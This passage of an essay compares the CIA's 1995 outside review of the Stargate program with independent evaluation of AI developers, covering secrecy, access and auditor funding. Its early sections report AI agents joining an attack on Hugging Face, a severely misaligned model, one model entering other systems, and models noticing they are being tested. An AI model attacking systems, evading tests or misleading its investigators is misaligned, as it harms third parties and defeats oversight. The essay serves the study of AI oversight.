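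The assessment also covered a decision made before release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. In September the company called leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior, though it had found no single root cause.

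Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the setting was real. A reviewer of the safety case might have spotted that gap, but only by thinking of a situation that Anthropic's staff had not considered.

### Could an outsider check the findings?

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check the quotations and the order of events. Repeating the experiments is harder, because they used the model without the safeguards that ship with the public products, and one of the other models was for internal research only. Outsiders also can't search the 481 million transcripts to see what Claude missed.

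One reason to want such checks is that Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and its staff could not read every classification. It also examined the fourth incident less closely than the others, and the day after publication it corrected two details, including how many systems the internal model had entered.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement gave METR eight weeks at first, with a possible extension, and wide access to transcripts and employees. The UK institute, also an outsider, already had the evidence on the separate incident in the British tests because it had run those tests itself. It published its own report alongside Anthropic's assessment in October.

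METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an example of an outside investigation at an AI developer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how hundreds of AI agents had joined in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the period they would cover, answered their questions and let them speak with nine of its researchers in some depth.

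At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of which they already had. To test whether the records were complete, they drew 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They estimated from this that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A similar check on the Stargate files might have settled some of May's complaints about missing evidence.

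But OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not repeat the attack with one fact changed. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents used a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

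Shortly before, METR had asked for more than this. It wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for what caused it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Does the review come too late?

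Retrospective review works well for incidents because the event has already happened. The investigator does not have to guess whether a test resembles real use, and a model's good behavior in later tests does not change the record. Reviewers can also check past assurances this way. If a company said in the spring that a model was unlikely to do something, a reviewer in the fall can find out whether the model did it.

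An incident can be reviewed only if somebody knows about it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. This argument is strong for Anthropic's first three, which nobody had detected when they happened, but weaker for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. A review limited to incidents the developer has reported can't show how many others the developer has missed or kept quiet.

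The more serious objection is that the models change before the findings come out. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, about 16 weeks later. When Anthropic explained the behavior of Mythos 5 in September, it already had Mythos 5.1.

A late review can still be useful if the company keeps using the same methods on later models. The partner that misconfigured a test may build the next one, and the people who chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 will face similar choices. Anthropic has made simulations of the incidents a standard part of its pre-release tests. The lower rates of harm in its newer models are encouraging, but tests built from old incidents are best at catching repeats of the same failure, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

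Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. METR (2026) likewise considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment at a model's public release. Regular assessments suit misalignment in particular, because staff often use a model before its release.

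Under either proposal, a retrospective review would still not be a safe basis for releasing a model whose first serious failure might be irreversible. That decision needs tests and safeguards beforehand, and a wide margin for what the tests may have missed. The review can help set that margin by showing how well the company's earlier assurances held up. Anthropic's tests before releasing Mythos 5 failed to reveal a serious problem, which is a reason to require more than clean test results for its successors.

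## What does secrecy do to an outside review?

AIR's panel could read the Stargate files only after officials had declassified them, as the CIA had planned in its February 1995 draft of a request to the DIA. The CIA could have looked for reviewers with security clearances instead, but by then it had chosen an open review.

An open review let the CIA use university professors from both sides of the argument and publish what they wrote. But the panel could read only what officials managed to declassify in a few months, and many of the files belonged to the DIA.

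### Declassifying the files

The CIA wanted the DIA to declassify its sponsorship of Stargate and the program's technical reports, and to lift the special limits on who could see the remaining files. It also wanted the DIA to hand everything over and to keep supplying the panel with unclassified information on request.

The DIA replied on May 10 that the CIA should make any decisions about declassification. It cited a new executive order, under which an agency that takes over a function also takes responsibility for that function's secrets. The DIA did not mind if the CIA released the bare fact that the DIA had run such a program, but it asked for two weeks' warning so its press office could prepare.

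The DIA was relying on a transfer that was not due until July 1, and the CIA was thinking of refusing it. The CIA recorded in its chronology that the DIA had declined "any further DIA action", and a CIA official apparently complained about the memo by telephone six days later. But the DIA had already removed the classified passages from 35 SRI reports, and those reports made up a large part of what AIR's panel received.

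The CIA did most of the remaining work. On June 1 it gave the DIA its two weeks' notice. It also told SRI that it would disclose their formerly secret relationship, and SRI later agreed. On June 21 ORD's director declassified three contract documents that the panel critically needed. According to the CIA's list of available documents, AIR would get another nine SRI reports only if the classified originals turned up in the contractor's files and someone then removed the secret passages. The panel eventually received more than 80 documents, and by August the CIA did not think further declassification was "essential to the review".

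Congress had asked for more openness, and the CIA also had reason to think the secret would not last. In notes dated May 15, an official at the CIA (1995) listed factors in the decision, including Russell Targ's requests for records, press reports that no agency had officially acknowledged, and "pending press attacks". By June, ABC News was asking questions. In draft answers for the press, the CIA (1995) saw "no reason why the results cannot be made public" once the review and some further declassification were finished.

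### Experiments that nobody else had tried

Hyman thought that secrecy had damaged the research long before the review began. He wrote in his report, which Mumford and colleagues printed, that almost none of the program's papers had gone through peer review until the last year or so, and that other laboratories had had no chance to try the improved methods and find their faults. He blamed secrecy "and other constraints" for the program producing only ten adequate experiments in more than twenty years.

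The sponsors also constrained the research by wanting answers to more questions than May had the resources to study. According to Paul Smith's *Addendum & Corrections*, Dale Graff, who had managed the program for the DIA, said that agencies and influential people had often forced May into experiments that did little for remote viewing as an intelligence tool. A researcher with a single secret sponsor cannot easily take a better idea to another sponsor.

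The program's supporters thought Hyman had exaggerated its isolation. The Society for Scientific Exploration's press release *Former Directors Dispute Conclusions of Government ESP Program Review by CIA* (1996) pointed out that a scientific oversight committee had guided May's work. Its members included a Nobel laureate, a former major general, and professors of statistics and psychology. Utts's university, UC Davis, noted in *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence* that the classified parts were the funding sources and certain applications, and that some results had recently appeared in refereed journals. A good committee can catch a bad design, but it is a poor substitute for having a rival laboratory that expects the experiment to fail run it independently.

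Secrecy also explains less than Hyman suggested. Anyone can test remote viewing with some photographs, a willing viewer and a judge, and much of SRI's early work was in the open literature. Marks and Kammann had tried to repeat that work without seeing any classified files. Secrecy is a good explanation for why nobody found the faults in May's later procedures, but a weaker one for why no outside laboratory had produced a sound remote viewing result.

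This problem is harder with AI developers' unpublished research, because an outsider can't repeat an experiment on a model that only the developer has. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents also rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Open publication brings in critics nobody would have thought to invite, such as the LessWrong user who challenged METR's reading of OpenAI's pretraining losses.

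### One document, one reader

AIR disclosed in a footnote that one document about the program stayed classified throughout the review. Michael Mumford read it and gave the rest of the panel an unclassified summary. The footnote does not give the document's title or length, or indicate whether it concerned the laboratory or the intelligence operations.

Mumford was a reasonable choice, since he had no position on psychic powers to defend. But he also had no background in parapsychology, and the arguments about Stargate often depended on small details, such as who had handled a drawing before the judge saw it. A newcomer's summary could easily leave out the sentence that Hyman or Utts would have found most important, and neither of them could check whether it had.

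Mumford was also one of the AIR staff members who ruled on the points where the two experts disagreed, and he had read a document that the experts knew only from his summary. Neither expert had a proper chance to answer the document if it influenced his ruling. If it was trivial, AIR could have reassured readers by describing it in general terms.

The CIA left this exception out of its own account. In its proposed strategy for Stargate, the agency wrote that it had declassified all the documents AIR requested and given them to AIR, and it made the same claim in its briefing slides. That claim could still be true if nobody had formally requested the document. But members of Congress who saw only the slides would not have known that anything had stayed secret.

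The most secret part of Stargate, its study of foreign psychic research, also had the fewest independent readers. AIR did not review it. Neither AIR nor the CIA gave secrecy as the reason, though an assessment of Russian research would presumably have relied on intelligence sources. Officers at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council reviewed the new assessment by Stargate's own officers, but the CIA did not formally coordinate it with the other intelligence agencies.

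May's complaint about missing evidence shows how hard it is to settle a dispute over secret records. According to the Society for Scientific Exploration, he estimated in 1996 that about 15 percent of the operational viewings had produced information as good as a reconnaissance photograph. Most of the operational data were still classified then, so readers could not check the figure.

May's figure came without the cases it was based on. But AIR printed the customer ratings, along with the contractor's reasons for doubting most of the perfect scores, so readers could decide whether those reasons were fair.

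Brundage and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI audits that is close to what AIR did with its classified document. A company could show its most sensitive information to only part of the auditing team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share directly.

One advantage of an AI summary over Mumford's is that the auditors can test the summarizer first. They could have it summarize documents they have already read in full and count what it leaves out. But a model that does well on ordinary documents may still miss the unusual one. Investigators who relied on AI agents to read transcripts at OpenAI found that the agents' mistakes could go unnoticed for a while. Auditors should also avoid using the audited company's own model if the audit covers that model's honesty.

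### The sponsor at the interview

According to Mumford and colleagues, the CIA representative attended AIR's interviews to explain their purpose and deal with security concerns. An Army counterintelligence officer talking to a psychologist from a private institute has to know which details are secret, and might say very little if nobody in the room can tell them.

But a security officer from the customer's own agency could have done that job instead of someone from the CIA, which was deciding whether to keep Stargate. AIR could also have accepted written comments from customers later, once a security officer had checked them for secrets.

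CIA staff may also have been present when the panel chose its evidence. Smith passed on a claim from Joe McMoneagle, another former viewer, that Hyman had met with two AIR staff members and two CIA representatives to sort through about sixty papers and decide which to accept. The claim is secondhand, and Smith had earlier said the ten experiments were chosen on a conference call. However, according to the CIA's own record, ORD held the panel's first meeting in July, so at least some CIA staff probably attended that meeting.

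AI evaluators can face a similar problem when they work inside the company they assess, as METR's team does at Anthropic. They have access to far more material, but a company can normally see what people search for on its own systems. If evaluators investigate whether a team hid a bad test result, their searches could warn that team. Employees may also hold back in interviews if they expect their manager to hear what they said.

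A contract can reduce these risks by guaranteeing private interviews and allowing only a security officer who has no part in building or releasing the models to see the evaluators' search records. The company would lose some of its ability to notice a leak quickly, which is a real drawback when the evaluators can see information that competitors would pay for.

### What readers could check later

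The CIA released AIR's report two months after AIR finished it, but readers at the time had little to compare it with. In March 1996 the Society for Scientific Exploration said that more than 80,000 pages of program material were still classified. The CIA then released documents gradually. The DIA's refusal to handle declassification became public in 1998, the list of documents available to AIR in 2000, and the CIA's chronology of the transfer in December 2006.

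The Black Vault's *The Stargate Collection*, a page on a website that archives government documents, puts the released collection at 89,901 pages in 12,301 files. The CIA first issued it on 15 CD-ROMs, as scanned images with computer-generated text too poor to be much use for searching. The website converted the scans into searchable files in December 2020. By then, the CIA (2017) had put the collection on its own site, along with millions of other pages that people previously had to consult at the National Archives in Maryland.

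Because of these releases, outsiders can now see that ORD wanted to end the program before AIR began its review, that ORD planned to pay May for his help, and that a CIA contractor worked on AIR's report. Nobody outside the agencies could have shown any of this in 1995, and Congress had no such memos when the CIA told it what AIR had concluded.

IRVA, the remote viewers' association, warns that many documents still have passages or whole pages missing, sometimes without explanation. It also says that files from intelligence projects often leave out the actual target, so a reader may have a viewer's complete description and no way to tell what it was supposed to describe. Files from most training sessions do include the target, so the public can check those sessions more easily than the intelligence projects.

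How an agency removes a passage also matters. In many of the released CIA memos, short codes such as SG1J mark where officials deleted names, so the reader at least knows that something is missing. In *Document Declassification*, a letter to SAIC, the DIA asked the company to make the deletions in the master copies and reprint the reports as unclassified, the method its lawyers preferred. A reader may mistake a reprint with unmarked gaps for the complete report.

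### Confidentiality terms in AI evaluations

Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers usually give evaluators access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR is unusual among evaluators in explaining its terms, so most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from METR.

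In METR's 2026 pilot, a company could drop out without readers knowing, which can distort the published record. Suppose 20 companies join a similar study, six get bad reviews, and four of those six leave. Readers see 16 reviews, of which two, or 12.5 percent, are bad, when the true share is 30 percent. If the evaluator could disclose that four companies had left, even without naming them, readers would know that the true share was between 10 and 30 percent.

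OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Only an informal understanding kept it from using that right, and such an understanding is least reliable when a finding would hurt the company most.

Anthropic said it redacted evidence in the fall because competitors could use it, and that reason is plausible. But the same figure can both help a competitor and alarm the public, and readers who can't see it can't judge which of these the company wanted to prevent. The redactions are easier to accept because METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

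Companies have a stronger case for withholding security details, such as a working method for getting around a safeguard, because publishing them could cause the harm the evaluation was meant to prevent. But an evaluator can usually report that the safeguard failed, how often, and how much effort the attack took, without publishing the method.

Governments also withhold test results. The UK AI Security Institute did not publish a figure that Epoch AI needed for its review, and that figure would have favored Mythos Preview. An unpublished result is therefore not always a sign of bad news, but it does make everyone else's estimate worse.

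### Remedies and their costs

Reviewers with security clearances could have read all 43 boxes of Stargate files without waiting for anyone to declassify them. But few people have both a clearance and the right expertise, and many of them have worked for the program under review. The Army Science Board's members lacked that expertise, and Utts had it partly because she had worked on the SRI project in 1987 and 1988.

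Secrecy can also keep a review's conclusions from the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Historical Review Panel* criticizes the panel of outside scholars that advised the CIA on releasing old records. The panel's chairman at the time, the political scientist Robert Jervis, explained that it did not disclose its recommendations because "heads of agencies are entitled to confidential advice". The Federation thought this secrecy partly explained why the panel had achieved so little. An agency can ignore private advice without giving a reason. If an AI developer insists on cleared reviewers, it should therefore agree beforehand that they may publish their conclusions.

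Secure access on the company's premises avoids some of these problems, since the evidence never leaves the building. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. A developer therefore can't easily argue that any access at all is too dangerous. When only a few people may read a document, at least two should read it, preferably with different views, and each should write a summary. If the CIA had let both Utts and Hyman read AIR's classified document, the panel could have compared their summaries and asked about any differences. Adding a second reader slightly increases the risk of a leak but makes the review much more reliable.

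A company could also publish a list of the documents it withheld. For each one, the list might give the type, date, length, reason for withholding it and whether the reviewer read it. A detailed list can itself reveal secrets, such as the existence of an unannounced model, so some entries would have to be vague.

The list is more useful if someone checks it. Suppose a company withholds 1,000 documents, K of which contradict its public claims, and an auditor reads 60 chosen at random. Each of the K documents has a 94 percent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is roughly:

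0.94ᴷ

The chance of drawing a clean sample falls to about 5 percent when K, the number of damaging documents, is 48. A clean sample is good evidence that the company has not hidden bad news on a large scale, but it could still miss nearly 50 damaging documents, and sometimes one is enough to matter. The auditor should read the items most likely to matter in full and sample the rest at random.

Reviewers also need the right to say that they did not see enough evidence. Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion when they lack the evidence for one, and an AI evaluator should be able to do the same without the company's approval. An evaluator who declines should name the missing evidence and the conclusion it affects. AIR told its readers about the classified document and the limits on its assignment, but it did not explain how either might have changed its findings. A reviewer could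 abuse this right by always asking for more, so the contract should list the expected evidence before the review begins.

Finally, a company can release the withheld evidence after a fixed delay. The right delay depends on why the evidence was withheld. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed it. Research plans lose their commercial value fairly quickly because AI advances so fast, but instructions for making a biological weapon may never be safe to publish.

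Releasing evidence after a delay doesn't help people who must decide now whether to trust a model. ORD's most revealing memos came out nine years after Stargate closed, too late to affect the decision. But evaluators and companies may be more careful if they know that others will eventually read the evidence. The physicists who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof conceded that the group applying such a delay should not set it. An AI developer and its reviewer should at least agree on the release date before the review begins, when neither knows whom the evidence will embarrass.

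## What happens when the reviewer depends on its client?

A reviewer free to read and publish everything may still go easy on a client that supplies its income or access. Such dependence is normal in auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

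### How the pressure works

Suppose a reviewer hopes for another job worth V from the same client, and a harsh report would lower the chance of getting it by d. Writing too kind a report is also risky. With probability q someone will expose it, and the reviewer will then lose L in fines and reputation. A reviewer who cared only about money would write the kinder report whenever

d × V > q × L

V can be access instead of money. An evaluator that charges nothing still loses a great deal if a developer stops letting it use unreleased models.

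Most reviewers care about more than money, but they can still lean toward the client without noticing. They may check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

Letting the client choose its reviewer can distort the outcome even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose five reviewers' honest opinions are normally distributed around the right answer, and the client hires the reviewer who has the most favorable opinion. On average, that opinion will be 1.16 standard deviations too favorable.

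### Which way the pressure pushes

The CIA did not want to take over Stargate, so a reviewer eager to please it in 1995 would have leaned toward a negative finding. An AI developer usually hires someone to judge its own system, so the same wish to please would bias the review in the developer's favor.

Readers should discount the findings that a reviewer is under pressure to reach, but not those that go against the pressure. Suppose half of all AI models are safe enough for some use. An independent reviewer approves 90 percent of the safe models and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, while a reviewer who depends on the developer approves 95 percent and 50 percent. Then 90 percent of the models the independent reviewer approves are safe, compared with only 66 percent of those the dependent reviewer approves. But 91 percent of the models the dependent reviewer rejects are unsafe, so its rejections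 are as informative as the independent reviewer's.

The discount applies in the opposite direction for AIR. Its advice to stop using remote viewing suited the CIA, so it needs support from evidence the CIA could not have influenced, such as the customer ratings from 1994. AIR's acceptance that the laboratory results beat chance is easier to believe because it did not suit the CIA.

### The experiment in Gujarat

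The best causal evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution board.

The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

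Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010. For those plants, the researchers chose each auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, which the researchers called "backchecks". In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors earning 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earning 52,500.

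Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that had kept the old system. For airborne particles, the ordinary auditors had put 73 percent of these plants just under the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it), but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. The engineers found 59 percent of plants over the limit, compared with the 7 percent the auditors had reported.

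The pattern held across the other pollutants, and the new system removed most of it:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the engineers | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the experiment did not succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors.

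Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the board rarely warned a plant of closure or ordered its electricity cut off for slightly exceeding the limit, but took one of these steps in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The estimated difference in average emissions depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

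The researchers could not tell which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, but that comparison was not randomized. The researchers argued that the changes depend on one another, and the formula above shows why. Random assignment and central payment bring d close to zero, backchecks raise q, and better pay raises L because a dismissed auditor has more to lose. Without backchecks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept reporting as before.

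### What applies to a field with few auditors

Assigning auditors by lottery works only if the auditors can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Only a handful of organizations can judge whether an AI model deceives its users, and a specialist in biological threats can't do that work for them. If there are only two or three candidates, a developer can guess who will come next and try to stay on good terms with all of them.

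An AI evaluator may also need months to learn how a company works, which would make yearly reassignment wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for settings like this, such as financial auditing. They noted that in a market with few auditors, each has more reputation to protect. But they added that in the United States, reporting had not stayed reliable without a regulator's oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

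Backchecks are the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same model file, without the evaluator knowing which fifth. This would catch invented or careless measurements, but not a lenient judgment that the overall risk is "low", because no instrument can measure that.

The fall in pollution is harder to reproduce, because it depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. An honest report on an AI model will change a developer's behavior only if customers, investors or a government act on it. The researchers warned that their results might not apply elsewhere, and that the effect could fade if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

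### Who pays the AI evaluators?

The main nonprofit and commercial evaluators have chosen quite different sources of money:

| Evaluator | Main sources of money | Payment from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | None, but free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Usually asks for market rates |
| Epoch AI | Grants and donations | Yes, for particular projects |

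METR's supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Barnes, of METR, once listed its openness to donations from individual employees of AI companies as an example of its "conflicting incentives", but METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading companies.

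METR still accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the companies cover part of its ordinary running costs. But METR depends on them more for access than for computing. Donors could pay for the use of public models, but they can't supply an unreleased model or its raw reasoning.

METR has been unusually frank about the effects of this dependence. In its account of the 2026 pilot with four developers, it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design, including the option to leave silently. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", though it stood by its conclusions.

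Leaving out weak and marginal claims is good practice. But it does harm if an evaluator drops only those that are unflattering to the client, and a reader of the finished report cannot tell whether that happened.

Deeper access may make reviewers more dependent on their client. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Such evaluators see far more, but they spend months among people whose work they must criticize. They also have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

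Apollo Research takes the opposite view from METR on money. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, which should generally come from whoever requests the work until a better arrangement exists. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

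The case for Apollo's position is that free work depends on donors, who may not give enough to cover every developer. Readers can also take an open fee into account more easily than a favor. But a flat fee doesn't remove the reviewer's hope of another contract.

In January 2026 Apollo also became a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors and began developing tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) said that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work. Apollo plans to offer the tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, so it could end up selling them to a developer whose models it evaluates. To protect its purpose, Apollo has reserved two seats on its future board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission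 first.

A paid reviewer doesn't necessarily write a flattering report. When Apollo Research assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it found much less misbehavior than in earlier models. But Apollo warned that the model also remarked more often that it was being tested, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. It also lists paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts such work, and that it charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidize its partners. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the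 industry it measures.

Government institutes don't take commercial fees. UK AISI argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. But a government may want AI companies to invest in its country, and its institute may need their cooperation to see unreleased models.

An evaluator that is independent of developers may still depend on donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving supports FAR.AI, another AI safety research organization. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving recommended a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo for work on what it called potential risks from advanced AI. A donor worried about those risks may be more impressed by an alarming finding than by a reassuring one.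 So a harsh report shows that pressure from the developer did not prevail, but the evaluator may still have been under pressure from donors.

Developers reply that their payments don't buy conclusions. OpenAI presents outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarized OpenAI's policy, OpenAI offers outside testers funding or subsidized computing but never ties payment to the result, and it reviews drafts only to prevent the release of proprietary or risky information. Those rules address crude bribery, but a company can still choose not to invite a critical tester back.

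### The FrontierMath affair

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of new and very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped create. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but neither organization explained how much of it OpenAI could see.

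The rest came out in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not known about the money. According to the post, most people believed the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the tests. The Decoder reported that the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential without knowing of OpenAI's part. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

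Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a final set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would receive only the problems in that set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

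Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract does not excuse all of the silence, because by its own account Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But outsiders could not check either statement, and a benchmark is supposed to make such assurances unnecessary.

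Reserving 50 solutions was a sensible remedy, but the sample was small. A model that can solve 25 percent of such problems would usually score between 13 and 37 percent on a random 50. The reserved set could therefore expose a model that had memorized a large share of the other answers, but not one whose score had risen only a few points through memorization.

Epoch's later behavior suggests that OpenAI's money did not control its results. In April 2025 Epoch published its own score for o3 of only about 10 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the benchmark had since changed, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's original score was false. A reviewer anxious to please OpenAI would have been slow to publish the lower score, but by then the affair was public and Epoch also had its own reputation to repair.

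Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such arrangements to the public without waiting for complaints. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the benchmark's current page, says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI remains a client and paid Epoch in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data. That June, Epoch released a revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Secrecy may have left fewer people to spot those errors, although anyone who makes such a test has to keep the answers out of training data.

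Although disclosure changed, ownership of the original problems stayed the same. Readers can now allow for OpenAI's advantage when they compare scores, which they could not do in December 2024. But a rival developer still has to compete on a test that OpenAI can study.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms that would stop a developer from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

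Governments could require every large developer to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. A levy of 1 percent on a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in California's law, would raise $5 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a voluntary fund of more than $10 million that AI developers and philanthropies set up in 2023. One recipient is SecureBio, which also evaluates models for Anthropic. A common fund keeps any single company from rewarding or punishing a grantee through it, but if contributions are voluntary, the contributors can collectively stop paying when they dislike the results. Even under a compulsory levy, developers would still control evaluators' access unless the law also required them to provide it.

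A regulator could choose the evaluator. If there are too few evaluators for a lottery, it could pick one from an approved list and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. Developers could then no longer look for a friendly reviewer, but a public body can have preferences too, as the CIA did in 1995. The official who picks the evaluator should therefore not be the one who must act on the findings.

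Fixed fees are simpler. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required clients to pay for ratings up front. A fee that the client cannot withhold protects the current report. Protecting later reports would take a multi-year contract that the client could not cancel over a finding it disliked.

American law also restricts the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess. A similar rule for AI would affect Apollo's monitoring tools and Epoch's commissioned benchmarks. A complete ban could harm such a small field, because evaluators learn a lot from building tests and doing research with developers. A narrower rule might forbid an evaluator from selling anything else to a developer during an evaluation and for a year afterward.

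Liability would make false reports more expensive, but Gujarat's auditors filed them even though they risked losing their licenses, because hardly anyone checked the reports. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice. Without such protection, heavy liability could drive out small nonprofits and encourage the remaining evaluators to avoid firm conclusions.

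A panel with a declared advocate and a declared critic, like the one AIR assembled, makes the client's influence harder to hide, though it doesn't remove it. Both experts see the same evidence, and each can point out what the other has overlooked. But a developer that picks its own critic can pick a weak one, so a regulator or the developer's established critics should choose. Both experts should receive the same fee and be free to publish separately. Unlike AIR's staff, the person who settles their disagreements should not owe the job to the client.

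Such a panel is less useful when a question has more than two sides or when nobody outside the company knows enough to argue against it. Readers may also dismiss each expert as predictable. But when declared opponents agree, it is unlikely that either did so to please the client. Hyman's concession that luck did not explain SAIC's results was credible because he had spent years criticizing such research and the CIA did not want to hear it.
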